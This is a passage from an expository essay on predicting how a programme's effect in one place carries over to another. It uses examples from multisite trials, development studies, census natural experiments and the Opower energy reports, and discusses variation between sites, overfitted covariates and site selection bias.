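The next table applies this to the 20 trials. The middle column assumes that one covariate explains 60% of τ² and the others explain none of it.

| Covariates in the model | Typical forecast error | Share of τ² the covariates must explain to beat the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.103 | – |
| 1 | 0.070 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.086 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.120 | 76% |

Adding nine useless covariates to a very good one makes the forecast worse than using no covariates. Tipton and Mamakos find similar thresholds for individual units. In a trial with 20 units in each group, where the variance of effects is 40% of the variance of outcomes, one moderator has to explain at least 34% of the variation in effects to predict better than the average effect, and three together have to explain 68%. With 100 units in each group, these figures fall to 8% and 16%.

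The model's fit to its own data hides this problem. With ten covariates and 20 towns, the average squared distance between the estimates and the fitted values is about 0.0034. This is less than the sampling variance of 0.0036, so an analyst who didn't correct for estimating the ten coefficients would conclude that τₓ was zero, when it is really 0.063. REML, which corrects for having estimated the mean, also corrects for the number of covariates in the model, but it can't correct for covariates that the analyst tried and dropped. If someone tests ten useless characteristics on the 20 towns and keeps the best one, it will typically explain about 17% of the variance of the estimates, and τ² will seem to fall from 0.0100 to 0.0083.

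The standard protection against overfitting is a leave-one-out check, in which the analyst forecasts each town from a line fitted to the others. For the five trials above, the root-mean-square error is 0.071 when all the towns are in the fit and 0.114 when each is left out in turn. Part of each error is sampling error in the town's own result. Subtracting 0.0036 from the square of each figure to remove that part, then taking the root, gives 0.04 and 0.10. The same check on the plain average gives 0.13, so the covariate still seems to help, but by much less than the fitted line suggested. If the analyst chose the covariate by looking at the data, she has to choose it again in every round without the left-out town, or that town will already have influenced the model.

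### Leaving out real sites

Orr, Olsen and colleagues (2019), in *Using the Results from Rigorous Multisite Evaluations to Inform Local Policy Decisions*, ran this check on three large American experiments. One used the admission lotteries of 36 charter middle schools. Another randomly assigned teachers in 132 schools to receive educational software and training. The third studied Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, at 84 local agencies. Orr and colleagues compared the unbiased estimate of the effect from each site's own experiment with five forecasts based on the other sites: their average effect, the average for a subgroup of similar sites, and meta-regressions with one, two or five moderators.

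They tried to test the moderators fairly. They started from characteristics that earlier researchers had thought important, such as pupils' poverty and previous achievement, and removed any that a local official couldn't know before adopting the programme. They then used the data to select from the rest, separately for each site they left out. They also subtracted the sampling variance of each site's own estimate from the squared errors.

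The table gives their typical errors in standard deviations of the outcome, averaged over four outcomes for charter schools, four for software and six for Head Start.

| Forecast from | Charter schools | Software | Head Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other sites | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Subgroup of similar sites | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| One moderator | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Two moderators | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
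| Five moderators | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The plain average had the smallest error of the five methods for eight of the 14 outcomes. Orr and colleagues used a sign test to compare it with each of the other four on every outcome. Of the 56 comparisons, nine showed a significant difference, all favouring the average. A sign test counts the sites where one method comes closer than another and ignores by how much, so the result does not reflect the size of the moderators' one big success. For grade 7 mathematics at charter schools, five moderators reduced the typical error from 0.35 to 0.16.

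These errors are as large as the effects, which averaged between −0.15 and 0.22. Orr and colleagues point out that the errors would probably be larger for sites outside the study, because every site they forecast had joined the same study at roughly the same time as the sites they forecast from.

Effects may still be related to site characteristics. The original charter-school evaluation found better results in schools with more low-income and low-achieving pupils. But adjusting for a real relationship can add more error than it removes when researchers have only noisy estimates from a few dozen sites. Orr and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, and it is consistent with the thresholds in the previous table.

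They also estimated how often a local official would make the wrong choice by adopting a programme whenever its forecast effect exceeded some minimum. With a minimum of zero, the official was wrong 42% to 54% of the time, about as often as by tossing a coin. With a minimum of 0.25, the range was 15% to 32%. I would read the first result with caution because, unlike the error figures, this calculation doesn't remove the noise in each site's own estimate.

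Suppose the true effect is 0.10 in every site, the forecast is exactly 0.10, and each site's own estimate has a standard error of 0.20. No official would choose wrongly, but the method would give a risk of about 36%.

### Study characteristics in development programmes

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, examined a far more varied collection of studies, on programmes in poor countries. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports that it covered 635 papers with 15,024 estimates for 20 kinds of programme. Vivalt found large differences between studies of the same kind of programme. Effects were smaller when a government ran the programme than when academics or charities did, even after controlling for sample size. Accounting for study characteristics "appreciably reduced" the differences between studies.

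According to Collins, a forecast from a similar study gets the direction of the effect right 61% of the time and its size wrong by about 249%. In a June 2019 talk with the same title, Vivalt gave 67% for the direction and a typical error of 2.15 times the average effect.

The talk also showed how much a covariate could do. For each pair of programme and outcome, Vivalt picked the one characteristic that best fitted the estimates, put it in a meta-regression and recalculated τ². These are six of the ten pairs. (Conditional cash transfers are payments to poor families who meet requirements such as sending their children to school.)

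| Programme and outcome | Studies | τ² | τ² with the covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, school enrolment | 36 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Cash transfers, school attendance | 8 | 0.0031 | 0.0029 |
| Cash transfers, labour force participation | 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| Deworming, height for age | 13 | 0.0500 | 0.0373 |
| Deworming, weight | 9 | 0.3587 | 0.1153 |
| Deworming, weight for height | 5 | 0.0189 | 0.0053 |

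Across the ten pairs, the median reduction was about 9% in τ², or only about 5% in τ. For cash transfers and enrolment, the pair with the most studies, τ fell from 3.2 percentage points to 2.8. In two pairs the estimate rose slightly, which happens when a covariate explains too little variation to make up for the degree of freedom used to estimate its coefficient.

The two large reductions come from few studies, and Vivalt chose each covariate for its fit. With five studies, the best of ten characteristics unrelated to the effect would typically explain 73% of the variance, so the result for weight for height is weak evidence. The result for weight is stronger evidence, because the chosen characteristic explained 73% of the variance across nine studies, where the best of ten unrelated ones would typically explain about 40%.

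In the talk, Vivalt called the overall improvement modest, which fits these figures better than the published abstract's wording does. One obstacle was that, although her team recorded the characteristics of programmes and samples, the papers often reported too few of them to use.

### Whether the remainder is irreducible

How much variation counts as intrinsic depends on the researchers' covariates and model. In a comment on the forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out…*, Vivalt writes that the amount of unexplained variation "clearly depends on what model you are using". By the law of total variance, adding a covariate lowers the average remaining variance or leaves it unchanged, although an estimate from limited data can rise. One analyst's τₓ is therefore an upper limit on τₓ for an analyst who knows more about the same contexts.

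Vivalt is less sure that anyone will find the right covariates. In her data, geography made little difference, and a result from Kenya did not predict other results from Kenya very well. She suspects, without convincing evidence yet, that small details of how people run a programme often matter more than the setting or the mechanism. The mayor settles some of those details only after her decision, when she hires the tutors.

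No covariate recorded beforehand can reveal later events that change the effect. Suppose that, of the 0.004 that remains in the 20-town example, 0.0025 comes from lasting, unrecorded differences between towns and 0.0015 from events during the school year, such as a teachers' strike or a flu epidemic. Even perfect records of every town would reduce τₓ only from 0.063 to 0.039.

The intrinsic part can be large in farming. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, followed 1,352 households in northern Ghana from 2009 to 2011 and estimated the return on what farmers spent at planting time, separately for 11 groups of villages in each year. The variance of the estimates was 4.71, of which sampling error accounted for 2.48. The remaining 2.23 implies that true returns had a standard deviation of about 150 percentage points, around an average return of 34%. In one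 group of villages, the estimates for the three years were 54%, −192% and 248%.

Knowing the place would not have improved the prediction much. Within a group of villages, the estimates varied from year to year with a standard deviation of about 121 points. That variation would make the groups' three-year averages differ by about 70 points even if every group had the same long-run return, and the actual averages differed by 58.

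Rosenzweig and Udry combined the estimated effect of rain on returns with long rainfall records for Ghana and for a village in India. In both places, they calculated that a single year's return has only a 6% chance of being within 50 percentage points of the long-run expected return, and a 4% chance of being within 30. They treated the estimated effect of rain as exact, although it is imprecise. The directly measured standard deviation of 150 points in Ghana implies about a 26% chance of being within 50 points, if returns follow a bell curve. Even then, a farmer's one-year trial would probably miss the long-run expected return by more than 50 points.

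Prices add to the uncertainty. With the same rainfall, the return was 50% to 70% higher in the year with the highest crop prices than in the year with the lowest.

The methods for measuring τ can also miss events like these. If all 20 tutoring trials took place in one year, something that affected every town that year would shift all the estimates together without adding to the spread between them, and a leave-one-out check would miss it too. Orr and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own test. Differences in rainfall between villages in a single year are a doubtful substitute for several years of data, because wetter villages also tend to be richer. When Rosenzweig and Udry used one year's differences to predict returns in later years, the correlation between predicted and estimated returns ranged from −0.20 to 0.44. With 11 groups of villages, none of these correlations is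 distinguishable from zero.

Forecasters can predict some shocks. India's weather service issues a monsoon forecast in late June, before most planting, and it has been moderately accurate in four of the villages that Rosenzweig and Udry studied. Farmers there already adjust their spending to the forecast, and a researcher could also use it as a covariate.

Even a shock that nobody can foresee may help researchers predict an effect once it has happened, if they know how strongly the effect depends on it. In Indonesia, Rosenzweig and Udry found that schooling raised wages more when the price of oil was high. An earlier study by Esther Duflo used 1995 earnings to estimate the return to a year of schooling at about 7%. Oil was slightly cheaper that year than its average for the decade, and Rosenzweig and Udry calculate that this made her estimate 0.3 percentage points too low. Had Duflo used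 earnings from 2000, when oil had jumped to $27.60 a barrel, the estimate would have been about 1.5 points too high.

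## A test on 142 census samples

Few treatments have been tested in more than a few dozen places, so researchers can seldom use real data to check whether τ stays constant as trials accumulate. Dehejia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a natural experiment that occurs in every country. Their study appeared as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021.

### Two boys, two girls or one of each

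In 1998 the economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans used American census data to show that parents, on average, like to have at least one child of each sex. Couples whose first two children are the same sex are therefore more likely to have a third. A child's sex is largely random, so these couples should otherwise resemble couples with one boy and one girl, almost as if they had been assigned to the two groups at random. Economists call this a *natural experiment*.

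The treatment is that a mother's first two children are the same sex. The outcomes are whether she has a third child and whether she works. The effect on work includes everything that follows from the children's sex. A third child may keep the mother at home, but two girls can also share clothes, which saves money.

Dehejia and colleagues repeated the experiment with records from IPUMS International, which collects censuses from around the world and recodes them to make them comparable. They kept married women aged 21 to 35 with at least two children, the oldest under 18. That left 11.8 million women, of whom 60% had more than two children and 46% worked. A context is one country in one census year. Data on third children are available for 142 contexts, from 1960 to 2007, and 128 of these also have data on work.

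The collection is unusual because the treatment and the outcomes are the same everywhere, so the effects differ mostly because of place and time. Vivalt's development studies mixed different versions of a programme, and the sites that Orr and colleagues forecast had all joined a single American study. The samples here include about 83,000 mothers each on average, and half of the estimated effects on having a third child have a standard error of 0.44 percentage points or less. However, governments cannot assign the sex of siblings, so any policy lesson is by analogy.

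### How much the effects differ

The average effect on having a third child is close to 0.04, or four percentage points. (A plain average of the 142 estimates is 3.4 points, and weighting them by precision gives 3.7.) Some of the individual results, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets:

| Census | Effect on having a third child | Effect on the mother working |
|---|---|---|
| China 1990 | 15.0 (0.14) | −0.2 (0.09) |
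| Armenia 2001 | 12.6 (0.71) | −2.1 (0.70) |
| Greece 1981 | 7.6 (0.47) | −0.1 (0.43) |
| United States 1980 | 6.1 (0.15) | −0.8 (0.15) |
| Brazil 1991 | 4.0 (0.15) | −0.2 (0.15) |
| Mali 1987 | 0.1 (0.45) | 0.3 (0.55) |
| Tanzania 1988 | −1.2 (0.27) | 0.2 (0.21) |

Cochran's Q for third children is 13,998 on 141 degrees of freedom, so the true effects clearly differ. The 142 estimates have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and sampling error accounts for about a tenth of their variance. Subtracting the sampling variance, as in the five-town example, gives a τ of 2.3 points, more than half the average effect.

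The effects on work are much smaller, averaging about a quarter of a point downwards, and only about one in ten is statistically significant. Their Q is 224 on 127 degrees of freedom, so sampling error accounts for more than half of their spread. Including three very small samples, two from Saint Lucia and one from Puerto Rico, makes the subtraction give a negative τ² because their estimates are so noisy. Without them, τ is roughly 0.45 points.

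Dehejia and colleagues also tested whether the effects follow a bell curve. Their test sorts the estimates by size and correlates them with the values a bell curve would produce, giving more weight to precise estimates. The squared correlation would be close to 1 for a bell curve. It is 0.93 for third children and 0.95 for work, both too low for chance to explain the difference from 1. The misfit is easy to see for third children, because China, Armenia and the United Kingdom have effects of 10 to 15 points and no similarly extreme effects balance them at the other end. This rules out a bell curve for the raw effects, but the departures that remain after using covariates could still follow one.

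### Which covariates reduced the error

Suppose a forecaster knows only about the women in the target census, such as their ages and schooling. Would that help more than knowing about the country? For each sample in turn, Dehejia and colleagues pooled the data from all the others. They fitted one regression to the mothers with same-sex children and another to the rest, used both to predict outcomes for the women in the left-out sample, and took the difference as the predicted effect. They did this with four sets of covariates:

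- none
- unit-level covariates: the mother's age, her education and her husband's, her age at first marriage, and all the interactions between these
- context-level covariates: income per head, the share of women who work, whether the legal system has British or French origins, and latitude and longitude
- both

For third children, unit-level and context-level covariates each reduced the error, the context-level ones by much more. For work, only the context-level covariates helped, and they reduced the error a great deal.

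A second method, the LASSO, gave the same ranking. The LASSO is a regression that limits overfitting by shrinking coefficients and dropping the weakest ones. When Dehejia and colleagues applied it to all the covariates and their combinations, it mostly kept context-level terms and products of a context-level and a unit-level term. How the mother's age mattered depended on the country.

There are reasons to expect a result like this. The effect on having a third child is larger in richer and better-educated countries, and smaller where women have more children. It is close to zero in much of sub-Saharan Africa, probably because most couples there have a third child whatever the sex of the first two. This tendency is a feature of the whole society, and a woman's own schooling would be only a partial measure of it. There were also few unit-level covariates, because censuses in different countries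 share little information.

However, the errors in this comparison are too large to be errors in predicting the effects. Predicting each effect on third children as the average of the others gives a typical error of 2.4 points. But the study's graph of the errors runs to 40 points on either side of zero, and its peak is about a quarter as high as that of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The mismatch is worse for work, where no two of the 128 estimated effects differ by more than 4.8 points, but in the study's regressions a difference of one standard deviation in the share of women who work goes with a change of 15 points in the error.

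The most likely explanation is that these errors include mistakes about the *level* of the outcome (how many mothers work or have a third child) as well as mistakes about the effect. Given the standard deviation printed beside it, the coefficient for women's work means that the error changes by about 0.9 points for each one-point difference in the share of women who work. One would expect roughly this if the regressions were predicting how many mothers work. A country's employment rate would naturally predict that better than its mothers' ages would. Dehejia and colleagues also say that such covariates probably predict well because they track the baseline levels of the outcomes.

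The heterogeneity tests are more reliable because they use the effects directly. Dehejia and colleagues recalculated Q after splitting each sample by the mother's education. For third children, this gave 533 groups instead of 142, and Q rose from 13,998 to 15,573. If education made no difference within a country, the 391 extra groups would add about 391 to Q. They added 1,575, so education matters, but about nine tenths of Q still comes from differences between samples. For work, 349 extra groups added 362, about what chance would produce. The conclusion that effects differ mainly between contexts therefore holds up, though education is the only unit-level covariate in this check.

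It's harder to tell how much the measured context-level covariates explain. The effect on third children has a correlation of 0.39 with income per head and 0.38 with the share of women with secondary schooling. Adjusting for either alone would remove about 15% of the variance of the estimates, lowering their standard deviation only from 2.4 points to 2.3. The two overlap, so together they would not explain twice as much. The full model presumably does better because it has more covariates and allows for nonlinear relationships and interactions, but we can't tell from the error graphs how much better.

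### What more samples added

Dehejia and colleagues predicted the effects in each year's censuses using only earlier censuses, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. They did this in four ways. The first averaged the effects in all the earlier samples. The second used the effect from the single earlier sample that a model of prediction errors selected as the best match. The other two used the effect from the geographically nearest earlier sample, one allowing earlier censuses of the same country and the other excluding them.

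The model's choice did best, and averaging everything did much worse. Errors from the model's choice ranged from about +8 to −5 points in the early years, and from +2 to −3 points from 1985 onwards. The nearest-sample rules also improved over time, and did much better when they could use the same country's earlier censuses. Dehejia and colleagues conclude that prediction became reliable once there were at least 50 samples. They count 54 by 1985, but their list of effects has 50 censuses through the end of that year.

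Part of this improvement may come from plotting one value for each year and method. If each value is an average, positive and negative errors cancel in years with many censuses. Nine of the years up to 1985 have a single census, so nothing cancels in those years. After 1985, only 2004 has just one. The later line would therefore look steadier even if individual forecasts had not improved.

A blunter test uses the average effect in the 50 censuses up to 1985, 3.2 points, to predict the effect in each of the 92 later censuses. The typical error is 2.7 points. The first 50 effects had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so a forecaster in 1985 who relied on that spread would have been too confident. China's 1990 census accounts for part of the error, but without it the typical error is still 2.4 points. In this case the earlier contexts were more alike than the later ones, and knowing their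 average precisely did not correct for that.

Forecasting from only the single best match also adds error. As shown earlier, the forecast error includes the reference context's own departure from what its covariates predict, as well as the target's. If the departures are independent, the error variance is at least 2τₓ². Averaging over many well-matched samples would remove most of the added error, which suggests that the study's best method could be improved.

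### Splitting the uncertainty

Dehejia and colleagues then built a 95% prediction interval for each census from the ones before it. They report it only for third children. The steps are:

1. Predict the effect in the target from the earlier samples, with a regression that the LASSO has pruned, and average the prediction over the women in the target.
2. Leave out each earlier sample in turn, predict its effect from the others, and record the squared difference between the prediction and that sample's own estimate.
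3. Fit a model that relates the logarithm of these squared errors to the covariates. This allows forecasts to be less certain for some kinds of country than for others.
4. Use the fitted value for the target's covariates as the total variance of its forecast error.
5. Split the total into the variance that comes from estimating the regression and the remainder, which is the intrinsic part.

The intervals narrowed slightly as samples accumulated and then stopped narrowing. The estimation standard error fell towards zero, but the intrinsic part did not. It was larger than the estimation standard error throughout, and was estimated at up to about 3.5 points for individual targets. Even when the forecast used more than 100 samples covering about ten million women, most intervals included zero. Under the study's rule, a target with such an interval would still need a new trial.

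This is the pattern in the invented tutoring example, where 200 trials left the mayor's forecast almost as uncertain as 20 did. The ratio of τ to the average effect is also similar, at one half in the example and somewhat more than half here.

The intervals contained nearly all of the effects that the censuses later showed, but this is an easy test to pass. An interval that uses no covariates, just the average of the 142 estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, runs from −1.4 to 8.2 points and contains 139 of the 142. Showing that the covariates improve the predictions would require clearly narrower intervals that still contain about 95% of the effects.

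### Does the split hold up?

The prediction errors in step 2 are measured against an *estimate*, so they also include the left-out sample's own sampling error. No step subtracts this sampling error, so the intrinsic part is too large.

Correcting for sampling error matters little for third children, because sampling error is about a tenth of the variance of the estimates, and half of that comes from four tiny samples from Puerto Rico and Saint Lucia. In a typical sample, the correction would lower a figure of 2.00 points to about 1.95. For work, sampling error is more than half of the spread, so an uncorrected split would be badly misleading.

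Step 3 errs in the opposite direction. The average of a set of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so turning an average logarithm back into a variance gives too small a number. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result is about 28% of the true variance, and a 95% interval would contain only about 70% of the effects. Since the study's intervals contain nearly all of them, the actual calculation probably included a correction that the description leaves out. (The printed formula for the interval also lacks a square root. Taken literally it would give intervals a fraction of a point wide, and the ones in the study's graph are far wider, so this must be a misprint.)

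The most important check is on estimation error, the part that falls to zero. The study covers ten million women, but all the women in one census share that census's departure from the average, so a standard error that treats them as independent would be much too small. The description of the method doesn't say how the study handled this. If we count contexts instead of women, the average of 142 samples has a standard error of about 0.2 points. A regression with ten context-level covariates would have a typical estimation error of about 0.7 points, by the previous section's formula for the error that covariates add. Both are far below 2 points, so intrinsic variation still dominates.

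It is less clear that intrinsic variation was larger in the early years. With the 25 samples available to a forecaster at the end of 1975, the same ten-covariate regression would have a typical estimation error of about 2.2 points, as large as the intrinsic part. The LASSO's pruning would reduce this error. From the mid-1980s on, intrinsic variation was larger however the study calculated the estimation standard error, but the claim that it was larger from the start depends on that calculation.

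### Sex selection and repeated countries

The natural experiment requires the sex of children to be random. Where many parents prefer sons, some may choose a child's sex, and families with two boys may then differ from other families in ways that also affect whether they have a third child. Dehejia and colleagues repeated their regressions of the prediction errors without China, India, Vietnam and Nepal, and the coefficients hardly changed. They also included the imbalance between boys and girls as a covariate and concluded that it matters, but its coefficient in the full model for third children is 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is compatible with zero.

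These four countries affect the measured spread more than the regressions suggest. China's two censuses are extremely precise and far from the average. Without them, Q falls by about 60%, to roughly 5,300, which is still far above its 139 degrees of freedom. Leaving out all four countries lowers τ only from 2.3 to 2.1 points, because τ, unlike Q, does not grow with the precision of the samples. So sex selection does not explain most of the intrinsic variation.

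A large effect in these countries is not necessarily a flaw either. Parents who want a son and have two daughters will often try for another child, which is a real effect of the children's sex. Census figures alone are not enough to separate this effect from the results of selection.

The 142 samples come from far fewer countries, and effects within one country are more alike than effects in different countries. The standard deviation of the estimates is 1.4 points between censuses of the same country and 2.4 points overall. When a method predicts the effect in the 1990 French census from all the other samples, those samples include other French censuses, so the test is easier than predicting the effect in a country with no census.

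For the 89 censuses that have an earlier one from the same country, using the previous effect as the forecast gives a typical error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 for forecasting the average of all 142. But the effect can change a lot within a country. In Venezuela it was 2.9 points in 1990 and 8.0 in 2001, and in Thailand it went from 1.9 to 4.6 to 7.8 and then 5.8 over thirty years. Similarly, a mayor whose town tried tutoring ten years ago would be better placed to predict its effect than one whose town never had, but she would still need an interval around her forecast.

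The figures also changed between versions of the study. In 2017, Dehejia and colleagues reported 166 samples from 61 countries. The manuscript accepted in 2018 and a 2019 working paper have 142 samples. Both still report 61 countries, but the list of effects in the 2019 version covers only 53, so the older number was probably never updated. The abstract of the 2021 article gives the number of replications only as over 100. None of this affects the main result, since in the 142-sample data the intrinsic variation is about ten times the standard error of the average.

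### From a third child to a mother's job

Economists study how having two children of the same sex affects a mother's work because it can help them estimate how much a further child changes her chance of working. In the 1980 American census, having two children of the same sex raised the share of mothers with a third child by 6.1 points and lowered the share who worked by 0.8 points. If the children's sex affects work only through the third child, then that child lowered the mother's chance of working by about 13 points (0.8 divided by 6.1). This technique is called *instrumental variables*, and the estimate applies only to women whose decision to have a third child depended on the sex of the first two.

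In *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation*, Bisbee, Dehejia and colleagues (2017) calculated this ratio for 139 censuses and predicted each census's ratio from the others. The predictions were reasonably good when there were enough reference samples, but their accuracy depended on the covariates.

Predicting a ratio is harder than predicting either of its parts. Where the effect on third children is close to zero, as in Uganda in 2002, dividing by it gives an almost meaningless number. The ratio also relies on the assumption that the children's sex affects work only through the birth of a third child. This assumption could fail because siblings of the same sex can share clothes or bedrooms, particularly in poorer countries. If the strength of any such other influence varies from country to country, it adds to the spread of the ratios, and a forecaster would count it as intrinsic variation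 in the effect of having a child.

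## When the new context differs from the reference contexts

The forecasts so far assume that the mayor's town is *exchangeable* with the towns that ran trials. This means that, after accounting for the recorded covariates, she has no advance reason to expect a larger or smaller effect in her town than in the reference towns. The effect in her town will still differ from the forecast, but under this assumption such differences average zero, and their typical size is the τ measured in the reference towns.

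Suppose that the 20 towns with trials all volunteered for them, and that volunteers tend to have keen head teachers and spare classrooms. Tutoring raises scores by 0.20 on average in such towns, but only by 0.12 in towns like the mayor's, which didn't volunteer. Her forecast is then too high by 0.08 on average. Call this bias b. The mean squared error now has three terms:

b² + τ² + SE² = 0.0064 + 0.0100 + 0.0007

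The typical error rises from 0.103 to 0.131, and the usual 95% interval contains her true effect only about 90% of the time. She would calculate a 97% chance that tutoring helps her pupils, when the real chance is 88%.

Another 180 trials in volunteer towns would shrink SE but leave b unchanged. The measured τ doesn't include b either, because it measures how volunteer towns differ from one another. A leave-one-out check wouldn't reveal b, since the town left out is always another volunteer. The bias matters even more for the minister with 50 new towns, because it is the same in all of them and so doesn't cancel. It raises her typical error from 0.030 to 0.085.

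### Unconfounded location and weaker versions

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, wrote the assumption down for the case of two places. Let D be 1 for a person in the target and 0 for a person in the reference context. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and X the recorded characteristics. Location is *unconfounded* if

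D ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) given X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among pupils with the same recorded characteristics, knowing which town a pupil lives in then tells us nothing more about the pupil's score with a tutor or without one.

Hotz and colleagues also require *overlap*, meaning that every kind of person in the target context must also occur in the reference context. If both conditions hold and the reference context has a randomised trial, the reweighting described earlier gives the target's average effect, because each kind of person gains the same on average in both contexts.

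Forecasting an effect does not require unconfounded location. If better schools in the target context raise every pupil's score by ten points, with or without a tutor, location is confounded but the gains from tutoring are the same. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, therefore assumes only that the effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is independent of location given X. To forecast an average effect, it is enough that people with the same X gain the same amount on average in both places.

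Even that assumption is implausible for a single pair of towns. With many towns on each side, a weaker assumption is enough, as Allcott explains, because individual towns may differ as long as the differences average out between places with trials and places without. The two-part account requires this condition (b = 0) and the same spread of effects on both sides. The second condition failed in the census data, where effects varied more after 1985 than before.

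Choosing the trial towns at random from all towns would guarantee that the bias b is zero on average. It would not reduce τ, so one town's effect could still be a poor guide to another's. Hotz and colleagues point out that only assigning *people* to places at random would solve that problem.

One advantage of the stronger assumption is that researchers can partly test it. Hotz and colleagues used four American job-training programmes of the 1980s, in Arkansas, Virginia, San Diego and Baltimore. They restricted the data to 7,916 women on or applying for welfare whose children were at least six years old. The programmes cost between $118 and $953 per trainee, and their effects on employment in the first year ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. But none of the control groups received services, so if location is unconfounded, women in one location's control group should do as well as similar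 women in the other three control groups.

They matched each woman to the most similar one elsewhere, by schooling, race, marital status, number of children and recent earnings, and then corrected for the remaining differences. This removed many of the differences between control groups among women who had worked in the previous year, but it worked less well for women who hadn't. Predictions for the trainees were about as good as those for the controls, which suggests that the different mixes of training mattered little.

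A good match between control groups doesn't show that the effects match. Allcott notes that the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting effects. In his data on electricity use, the test was uninformative because untreated households' use depends largely on the weather, while the effects differ for many other reasons.

Overlap can also fail on variables that describe a whole town. If unemployment is 4% in the reference town and 9% in the target, nobody in the trial lives with 9% unemployment, however many people it includes. Hotz and colleagues call the influence of such variables *macro-effects*. A researcher with several reference towns can fit a line relating the effect to unemployment, as in meta-regression, but two towns allow at most a straight line in one variable.

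### The first ten utilities

Allcott's study shows how large the bias can be. The American company Opower ran a programme in which electricity companies posted "Home Energy Reports" to their customers, comparing each household's electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized houses and giving tips for saving energy. By February 2013 the programme had been tested in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. The treatment was much the same everywhere, so the effects differed mainly because of the customers and the places.

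Opower's founders began with personal contacts, then cold-called other utilities they thought might be interested. They approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Neither Opower nor the utilities knew much about where the reports would work best, so they mostly weren't deliberately selecting sites with large effects.

The first ten programmes covered 508,000 households and cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used them to forecast the average effect in the other 101, adjusting for household characteristics in two ways:

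| | Average saving in the 101 later programmes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by reweighting households | 1.67% |
| Forecast by linear regression | 1.92% |
| Actual result | 1.26% |

The regression predicted savings less accurately than making no adjustment. In the first ten programmes, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and these homes were three times as common in the later programmes. The regression therefore raised its forecast by about 0.24 points, although the later programmes saved less. Its forecasts for individual later sites were uncorrelated with the actual savings there.

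The average for the first ten sites differed from the overall average by at least 0.41 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 111 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.45 points and an average standard error of 0.18, so τ is about 0.41. The average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically differ from the overall average by about 0.14 points, roughly a third of the actual difference.

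The bias was about the same size as τ, but it matters more for a national prediction than for a local one. A utility predicting the effect on its own customers would already have a typical error of 0.43 points, and the bias would raise that to about 0.6. For a national planner, local differences would mostly cancel, so the bias would be nearly the whole error. Allcott calculates that the bias would overstate the first-year savings from a nationwide programme by $560 million to $920 million.

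The early sites were unusual in several ways. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who have more to save, and moved on to other customers later. On average, each further programme at the same utility saved 0.09 points less than the one before. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the reports worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they pay less attention to what the company sends them.

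Allcott had data on all of these utility features, but they explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Judged by their utilities' characteristics, 61 of the 101 later sites were unlike any of the first ten. Adding more sites didn't help much either. The error in the average would have fallen steadily if researchers had chosen sites at random, but in the order sites actually joined, it did not come close to that of a random sample until the last 10 to 30 of the 111.

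Selection of this kind is common. When the US government wanted to evaluate its main job-training programme in the 1980s, it approached 200 local sites, and 16 agreed. Two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. The operation became nearly twice as common afterwards, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Selection can also make the effect smaller in a trial than elsewhere, because an organisation willing to test a new programme may already run several good ones, leaving less for the new one to improve.

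### More characteristics than sites

Recording every feature of a site that could matter may not remove the bias, because studies often have fewer sites than such features. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong examine this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. They assume that each site-level term adds to outcomes in proportion to its value, but let the effect of individual characteristics take any form.

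The main example has six source sites and nine site-level terms. Comparing five of the sites with the sixth gives five equations in nine unknown coefficients, so at least four combinations of the coefficients stay undetermined even if researchers know the effect in every source site exactly. More people in each trial would make the five equations more precise but would not add another equation.

A smaller example shows what this means for a forecast. (The numbers are theirs divided by ten, which makes them plausible for tutoring.) Two features of towns matter, say the share of weak readers and the share of poor families, each measured in steps above some baseline. The effect in a town with values c₁ and c₂ is

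θ = θ_base + c₁β₁ + c₂β₂

Town A has the values (0, 0) and a known effect of 0.10, so θ_base is 0.10. Town B has (1, 1) and a known effect of 0.22, so β₁ + β₂ is 0.12. The data do not determine how to divide the 0.12 between the two features.

The effect in a town at (2, 2) is 0.10 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.34, however the 0.12 divides between β₁ and β₂. The effect in a town at (1, 0) is 0.10 + β₁, and the data don't determine β₁. If β₁ is 0.12 and β₂ is zero, the effect is 0.22. If β₁ is −0.30 and β₂ is 0.42, the effect is −0.20, so tutoring does harm there, and both known effects still fit perfectly. Oddly, the data determine the effect in the town that lies beyond both reference towns, but not in the town that shares one value with each. A target's effect is determined when its characteristics are a weighted combination of the source sites' characteristics, with weights that add up to one and may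 be negative.

To narrow the forecast, the forecaster has to limit the coefficients. Suppose she is confident that neither feature changes the effect by more than 0.10 per step. Because β₁ and β₂ sum to 0.12, β₁ must then be between 0.02 and 0.10, and the effect in the town at (1, 0) is between 0.12 and 0.20. With a limit of 0.06 per step, only β₁ = β₂ = 0.06 fits, and the forecast is exactly 0.16. Any smaller limit contradicts the data, because no coefficients fit.

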